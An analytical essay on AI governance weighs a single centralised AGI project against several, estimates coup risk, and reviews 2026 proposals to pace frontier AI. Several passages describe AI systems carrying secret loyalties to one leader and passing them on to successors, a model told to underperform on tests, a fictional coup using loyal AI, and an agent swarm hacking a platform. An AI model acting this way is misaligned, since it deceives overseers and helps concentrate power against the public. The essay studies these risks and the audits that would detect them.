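A third possibility is for governments to build AGI together. Forethought explores this in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers and notes that it describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a podcast about the series, Forethought discusses a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first global network of communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

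The choice of members and voting rules matters most if AI improves so fast that nobody can catch the first developer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would then become a de facto world government. Pooling the members' chips and researchers would make one project more likely to get that far ahead. Whether pooling also makes a race less likely depends largely on whether China is a member. Its membership would give the two main rivals less reason to race, but without it, Chinese leaders may see little difference between the coalition and Amodei's entente.

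### How centralising concentrates power

Merging the leading AI projects would remove the rivals who now check one another. Competitors have the expertise to notice misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell good systems promptly to keep their customers, so the public gets AI that isn't far behind what the developers use. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would lack these incentives. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president can give more attention to one project than to five.

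That closeness is a problem for people who want a merger to limit the power of technology executives. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that something as dangerous as AI can't be left to oligarchs. But nationalising and merging the companies would put their AI under a president who already commands the armed forces. Doing so could reduce the executives' power and still leave fewer people in control.

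Secrecy would add to the danger. The threat of foreign spies is a good reason to limit who can use the most powerful models, but the project's head could demand an exemption that employees, auditors and legislators wouldn't get. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader could instruct a loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

Computing power would become a source of labour as well as a research tool. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as human brains by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. Whoever allocated a merged project's chips could then assign a workforce of that size to political strategy, hacking or weapons design without hiring anyone who might object.

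The last step is for AI to replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. AI systems could do these jobs and obey one person. They could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Systems with secret loyalties can pass them on to the next generation of AI they build, and so on until the army is using AI with the same loyalties.

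Forethought imagines how these steps might fit together. In 2030 the American government merges frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus" and puts a Dr Reeves in charge. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

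Such a coup would require AI far beyond today's, and some versions would require armies to hand over much of their work to it. A plotter wouldn't need a whole army, though, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but so far the deception has been basic and easy to detect. Keeping several companies separate wouldn't remove the danger, because a president could still demand loyal systems from all of them. The argument against merging them is that it would make each step of a coup easier.

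### Estimates of extreme concentration

Taylor and MacAskill give rough estimates of this danger in their Forethought note on timelines. They count concentration as extreme if fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, and they assume that no AI takeover happens. The first three rows below are Taylor's inputs.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
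|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of a coup if it does | about 22% | about 10% | about 7% |
| Chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Taylor's odds of avoiding extreme concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| MacAskill's odds of avoiding extreme concentration | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |

Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China dominates. For 2027, the total risk is therefore 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%. She expects American coup risk to fall on longer timelines because AI would probably improve more slowly and the world would be better prepared. But a Chinese advantage also becomes more likely, so the overall risk hardly falls. MacAskill also uses 50% for China, and he uses 10% to 20% for the United States, depending on the year.

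MacAskill got his odds by multiplying guesses, so their decimal places don't make them precise. The definition of extreme concentration is also narrow. It excludes a world run by 100 people, although both researchers think such a world would be less likely to be governed by good values. The figures compare timelines rather than numbers of projects, so they don't show how much a merger would add to the risk.

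They do allow a rough check on the argument that the United States should centralise to beat China. Suppose a single American project shifted China's entire 10% chance of dominance in the 2027 scenario to the United States. On Taylor's inputs, extreme concentration would still become more likely if the project also raised American coup risk from 22% to more than about 25%.

In the 2045 scenario, American coup risk could rise much further before the total risk increased. If a merger shifted 20 of China's 50 percentage points to the United States, that limit would be almost 23%, up from 7% now. So if the goal is to avoid extreme concentration, beating China is a weaker reason to centralise on short timelines, when people are most likely to call for a crash programme. Someone who thinks a Chinese dictatorship would be much worse than an American one would accept a larger increase in coup risk.

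### The case for one project

Supporters of centralising expect a single project to be safer as well as faster. Western companies would no longer have to cut corners for fear of falling behind one another. The project could have government-grade security, with fewer separate systems to defend. And if pooling chips gave the United States a longer lead over China, the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI is advancing from human level to superintelligence.

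Another argument for a single project is that each additional project is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control. If each of five projects independently had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95⁵). But if all five use similar methods, they may all succeed or all fail, and merging them would reduce the risk much less.

Forethought also finds problems with the other arguments. Regulation could restrain Western companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety, as when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. A merged project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and with more resources. If China also centralised, the American lead might not grow at all. A government that had justified the project as necessary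 to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

The merger might slow AI development instead, because large government projects are bureaucratic and the merger would reduce the competition that encourages new ideas. That would undermine the plan to outrun China, but someone who mainly fears short timelines might support the project in the hope that it slows development.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% has more reason to accept a risk of dictatorship in exchange for slower, safer development, if a single project would deliver that.

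Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI is useful to ordinary people, and a single project that kept its best systems to itself would deprive them of tools for earning a living, getting advice and checking what the government says.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that make racing attractive: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. From these assumptions they derive three dangers.

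The first danger is that the project could provoke a war. If American superintelligence could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Better security could make an attack more likely, because a rival who can steal the technology has less need to destroy it. China might hold back if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

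The second is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to copy it or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. But a sudden jump leaves researchers the least time to find out whether their methods for controlling weaker systems still work on the stronger ones.

A third danger is that the United States could win a race meant to protect democracy from China, then lose its own democracy to the few people who control the AI. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any domestic opposition to those people.

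Supporters of racing can answer some of this by arguing that Chinese leaders may not yet take superintelligence seriously and so may not attack until it is too late. Katzke and Futerman reply that China would then not be racing, so the United States would have no race to win. That reply is incomplete, because China could start racing later, and an early start might still give the United States a useful lead. But it would be hard to keep China unaware while Congress openly funded a new Manhattan Project.

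Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, like the earlier game in which each developer races only if it expects the other to. These payoffs follow their description. (Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.)

| Payoff to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 2 − q. Holding back is better when q is below 8/9, or about 89%. An agreement could therefore work even if each side had serious doubts about the other.

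That result depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If permanent domination by the rival counted as −50 instead of 0, racing would be better whenever q was above about 14%. A value of −50 seems closer to their assumption that states treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. The argument that racing is dangerous would still hold, but inspectors would have to provide much stronger reassurance.

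Katzke and Futerman give an example that leads to the same conclusion. In it, American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would have to bring China's chance below 10% to change their decision.

They are optimistic that inspectors could do this, because large data centres are easy to see and a superintelligence project should look different from ordinary civilian AI. They acknowledge that inspection would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. It is also doubtful that a superintelligence project would look different, because leading companies already use enormous clusters to train commercial products while openly pursuing superintelligence.

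### If concentration was coming anyway

Some people support a single project because they think AI development will end up in very few hands in any case. If so, it may be better to start early and design the project well than to let a frightened government improvise one during a crisis. Forethought agrees that an early, well-designed project would be better if centralisation were inevitable, but doesn't think it is.

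The main economic argument for expecting a single project is that training costs are rising so fast that only one developer will be able to pay them. Rising costs suggest there will be fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

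Another argument is that the first company to automate AI research will leave the others behind. A government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Governments will probably get involved in AI development for national security reasons, but they can do so through contracts and partnerships instead of a merger.

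On the other side, in its work on coups, Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development. A leading company would lobby against the measures that could stop this.

A made-up example shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a future with several projects is worth 50, one with a well-designed single project 60, and one with a badly designed single project 20. Without planning, a centralised project has a 25% chance of being well designed. A campaign would make centralisation certain and raise that chance to 50%. Drafting a good design without campaigning would also raise it to 50%, but would not change the odds of centralisation.

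| Chance of centralisation without a campaign | Do nothing | Campaign for a single project | Only prepare a good design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44 | 40 | 47 |
| 80% | 34 | 40 | 42 |

The campaign does good only if the chance of centralisation was already above 50%. In both rows, preparing a design is better than campaigning, because it improves the few-actor scenario without making it more likely. A good design might make a merger easier to win support for. But if the chance of centralisation starts at 30%, the design would have to raise it to 60% before doing nothing became the better choice.

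In these figures, the campaign's only benefit is a better design. Someone who thinks a merger would also prevent an AI takeover would value a single project more, and might support the campaign even if centralisation were unlikely without it.

Believing that a merger into a single project is inevitable can also make it more likely. Officials who expect a merger have less reason to enforce competition law, and companies may start negotiating for a place in the project instead of opposing it.

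### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most useful safeguards work whether there is one project or several. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, in which outside experts can examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Companies could start these audits now, without merging. If a government later centralised development, the practice would already exist and auditors would know what access they needed.

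If three auditors each had an independent 50% chance of finding a secret loyalty, the chance that all three missed it would be 12.5%. With a single project, the auditors' failures would be less independent. The project might know far more than any outsider about how to hide a loyalty, and auditors might have to rely on its own AI, which could share the loyalty and conceal it. Having several capable developers is a safeguard because auditors can use one company's AI to check another's.

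A single project would also need several overseers. Forethought suggests congressional committees, courts and ideally allied governments, with rules that stop any one official from making the most important decisions alone. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers and divide command of it so that nobody controlled enough AI to stage a coup. But overseers from different institutions may belong to the same party or depend on the same president for their jobs. In a war, they may also take only a day to approve decisions they would normally debate for months.

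Governments can also limit what the project does. Forethought suggests limiting it to the initial training of models and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. That would preserve some competition, but the project would still decide when to release each model and would have the best one before anyone else.

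A powerful leader could change any of these limits. Companies that share their AI to keep up with competitors have to go on sharing or lose business, but a single project would share only because a rule required it to. Forethought replies that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came up. Safeguards that take time and effort to dismantle could therefore still prevent many coups.

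An expiry date would end the project by default, so continuing it would require a new decision. A law might close the project after two years unless large majorities in both houses of Congress voted to renew it. The law would also have to specify what happened to the chips and models, because the same people would keep their power if they kept the chips and models under another name. Returning the chips to several companies and giving each a copy of the models would restore some competition.

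Legislators often renew temporary powers, however. Congress extended surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 several times before some of them lapsed in 2020. A deadline could also tempt the project's leaders to rush for a breakthrough to show before the vote. And a leader whose AI had already replaced soldiers and officials might ignore the deadline. The first expiry date would therefore have to come before AI could do those jobs, while other people could still enforce the law.

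## Choosing actions once both effects are counted

A funder may have to choose between starting an AI company, working towards a treaty and preparing for an emergency. Any of these could change both how likely a scenario is and how well it goes, so the funder can evaluate each one using the same steps.

1. Name the scenario precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it happened, such as "AI does all the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2028". Write down what would happen instead.
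2. List what the action would do if the scenario happened, and estimate how much better things would go.
3. Estimate how far the action would raise or lower the scenario's probability, with a low, a middle and a high figure. Leave out whatever others would have done anyway.
4. Add other people's reactions. Rivals, investors and governments may copy the action, counter it or relax because of it.
5. Compare the total with the best way of preventing the scenario for the same money and staff.
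6. Set a date to review the decision while it is still easy to reverse. A funder can end a research grant after a year, but can't easily close a company that has outside investors and a thousand employees.

### Three proposals compared

In the two-scenario example, the hard scenario has a 30% chance and a value of 20, and the alternative has a 70% chance and a value of 70. Suppose the funder can afford only one of three equally expensive proposals. Emergency safety research, such as methods for containing an AI system that misbehaves, would add 3 units of value within the hard scenario without changing its odds. A new frontier developer, a company that builds AI as capable as any in the world, would add 6 units there because careful people would run it, but it would raise the hard scenario's odds by four percentage points. Work on verifying agreements, such as helping countries check each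 other's use of AI chips, would lower those odds by two percentage points.

| Action | Value added in the hard scenario | Change in its odds | Leverage weighting | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency safety research | 3 | None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New frontier developer | 6 | +4 points | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Verifying agreements | 0 | −2 points | 0 | 1.0 |

The full count uses the method derived earlier. With the new developer, for example, the expected value is 0.34 × 26 + 0.66 × 70 = 55.04, against 55 if the funder does nothing. Leverage weighting ranks the developer first and verification last, and the full count reverses that order.

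That order could easily change. If the developer raised the odds by only one point, it would gain 1.36 and rank first. Each further point reduces that gain by 0.44, so the developer ranks above verification if it raises the odds by less than about 1.8 points, and does harm if it raises them by more than about 4.1.

Other people's reactions could account for the whole difference between one point and four. Suppose the company's own research adds one point, and rivals who hurry to keep up add three more. The company will then seem the best of the three proposals to founders who count only their own research, and the worst to critics who also count the rivals.

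Verification leads emergency research only narrowly. Each point by which it lowers the odds is worth 0.5, and it must lower them by more than 1.8 points to stay ahead. If other funders cut back their own prevention work because this funder had taken it on, the two-point reduction might shrink to 1.5 points. Verification would then score 0.75 and fall behind emergency research.

### What to find out first

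A funder who is unsure about these numbers can calculate which of them is most worth learning. Suppose the developer is equally likely to raise the odds by one point or by four. Its average score is 0.70, so verification is the better choice. If the funder could learn the true figure before choosing, it would back the developer in one case and verification in the other, for an average of 1.18. The information is worth 0.18, a fifth as much as the programme of emergency research.

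By the same method, learning whether the developer would add five units or seven within the hard scenario is worth only about 0.01, because verification is better in one case and almost as good in the other. Learning whether the hard scenario's probability is 20% or 40% is worth 0.15, so better timeline forecasts are useful too. But forecasters already work on that question full time, whereas hardly anyone has measured how much a new developer speeds up its rivals. A funder could probably learn more per dollar from a study of how companies changed their release dates and budgets after a competitor appeared.

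### Preparing without provoking

A funder who fears provoking a race can draw up a plan now and carry it out only if certain evidence appears. For example, a test of AI research ability might give an alarm 80% of the time if the hard scenario is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't. An alarm would then raise the probability of the hard scenario from 30% to about 77%. Suppose the funder started the new developer only after an alarm, and the company still added six units of benefit in the hard scenario and four percentage points to that scenario's probability. The plan would be worth about 0.9 units on average, compared with 0.04 for starting now, because the four extra points do the same harm but the company is much more likely to be needed. Even if the late start halved the company's benefit, waiting would be slightly better than starting immediately.

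A new company takes years to build, so an alarm would probably come too late to start one. Triggers suit actions that people can take quickly, such as moving staff to safety work or stopping a training run. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a trigger for AI developers. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer and then the others pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. A company that would lose months if its model failed has a reason to test less rigorously, so outsiders would need to run the tests or at least watch them.

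Developers can also make commitments that depend on what their rivals do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 5 if it races alone. Over ten rounds, each gets 40 if both hold back throughout. If one developer races from the first round and its rival notices after one round and races too, the first developer gets 5 once and 2 nine times, or 23. Cheating from the start gives a higher total than holding back only if the rival takes at least seven rounds to notice. The arrangement is weaker near the end, when a rival that notices cheating has little time left to respond.

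*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a commitment of this kind for American and Chinese companies. All of them would release new frontier models less often, and each side could speed up again if the other did. Release dates are public, so they are easier to check than a cap on computing power. But a company could keep its best models private and use them for its own research, which is how AI research would become automated. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, so the commitment would need inspectors as well as a release schedule.

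Splitting the money between preparation and prevention makes sense if the first half of each budget achieves more than the second. Suppose half the money buys 70% of the effect. A funder who pays for half of the emergency research and half of the verification work then gains 1.3, more than from funding either one in full. If half the money buys only half the effect, splitting gains about 0.94, slightly less than spending everything on verification.

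### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

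Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down in case it became necessary. Their request is close to the verification work in the example. American researchers designing inspections would give a rival little reason to speed up. But a company that expects a limit next year has a reason to get past it this year, so the gap between announcing a limit and enforcing it should be short.

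John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, common knowledge alone wouldn't be enough to get them to coordinate.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down now. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed an extra year or two could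 greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, Anthropic would, on its own, give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there were still no new laws by early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

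On 30 November, Amodei followed with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei calls for risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will start with an experimental wait of 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

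If the chance of fully automated AI research rises by 15 percentage points a year, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay across the whole industry would lower it by about 1.7 points. A company acting alone can delay the frontier only by as much as it leads, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone delays for six weeks and its closest rival is two weeks behind, the rival takes the lead after two weeks, and the chance falls by only about 0.6 points. If Anthropic isn't ahead, the chance may hardly fall at all.

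The length of the wait matters too. If a developer produces a new frontier model every four months and can't start improving on it until the wait ends, a 14-day wait slows it by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days slows it by 33% to 43%. These are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

Announcing a slowdown can also attract money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the caution or taken the warning as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. One morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation, but it suggests that a careful company can announce a delay without scaring investors away.

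### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning its rules would favor the largest companies. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. For example, a compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 50% for a startup with $20 million. Sarma and colleagues gave the same warning about badly designed safety rules.

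This is a good objection to rules that cover every developer. It is much weaker against rules that apply only above a high level of capability, as in the AI Futures Project's definition of pacing, because few startups build systems that capable. But such a threshold could exempt smaller models that people can download and customise. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about these models, which might have few guardrails.

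In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily and argued that they should face product liability rather than a system of official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But a company that slows down alone delays the frontier very little, and no court could compensate the victims of an AI takeover. Amodei and Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) both want regulation in addition to liability.

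Some critics distrust the source of the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to list its shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit that slows every company equally would protect the leader's position. Such a limit could still lower the odds of the hard scenario, so Karpf's point is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing or enforcing it rather than evidence that it would do harm.

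Mowshowitz's criticism deals more directly with the effect on the odds. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company leads others to copy its safety practices. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could set an example from second place.

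The two-scenario example shows why that could matter. Suppose the new developer stayed a close second, adding four units within the hard scenario but raising its odds by one point instead of four. It would gain 0.74 units on balance instead of 0.04. Amodei could answer that a company in second place has much less influence on its rivals. If the developer added fewer than about 1.7 units, being second would be worse than leading, even with the smaller effect on the odds.

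Competition law is a more practical obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit supply. In his September essay, Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are legally challenging and will need government support.

This makes conditional commitments harder, because "We will slow down if you do" is a sensible offer in a race but also sounds like an invitation to restrict supply. Companies can reduce the legal risk by each making its own commitment or by asking a government to impose the same rule on all of them. Amodei prefers a law partly because it would bind companies that refuse to volunteer.

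### What developers have promised

Few of the developers' current promises depend clearly on what rivals do.

| Promise or proposal | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Now, whatever rivals do | No law stops Anthropic from ending it |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | After each model that "advances the frontier" | It is experimental and short |
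| Anthropic stops building AI | If it comes to believe that AI can't be built safely | Outsiders can't easily check a belief |
| OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence | If the leading developers share the limits | It needs an agreement or a law |

Some older safety policies have conditional clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do. A company could instead promise to do more if its rivals do more. For example, Anthropic could offer to extend its wait from 14 days to 60 if OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted the same wait and let the same evaluators check it. The offer should have an expiry date so that Anthropic can reconsider if the others don't reply.

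### Common mistakes

People often overestimate their own influence, and a quick way to notice this is to compare their estimate with a larger actor's effect. By the highest estimate above, a $5 billion investment in Anthropic raised the odds of early automation by 0.3 points. Someone who says that a $5 million grant will change those odds by a full point is claiming more than 3,000 times as much influence per dollar. That is possible if a rare project would not exist without the grant, but the person should be able to explain how.

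Others count their influence only when it is convenient. A company might take credit for improving its rivals' safety practices and then insist that the race would go just as fast without it. Amodei does better by admitting both effects, but he calls the good influence "very strong" and says of the acceleration only that Anthropic has tried to manage the tension. His evidence for the good influence is that rivals take more interest in a safety practice after job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Anyone counting both effects fairly has to look just as carefully for evidence of harm, such as a rival that released a model earlier than planned after Anthropic took the lead.

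Fear of causing a scenario can also keep people from preparing for it. In the example, the emergency research is worth doing unless it raises the odds of the hard scenario by more than about 1.9 points. Someone who opposes the research should be able to describe how a plan for containing a dangerous system would speed up a developer or alarm a rival. If they can't, they are probably giving up a gain of 0.9 to avoid a much smaller harm.

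Supporters of agreements are more likely to treat a rival's restraint as certain. They then have no plan for a rival that cheats, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons, or refuses inspections. In the example, the two-point benefit of verification depends on the other side letting inspectors in. If there is an even chance that it won't, the work lowers the odds by one point on average and scores 0.5, which puts it behind emergency research. The funder could then pay for one year of verification work, put the rest of the money into emergency research, and check at the review date whether any rival government has agreed to a trial inspection.
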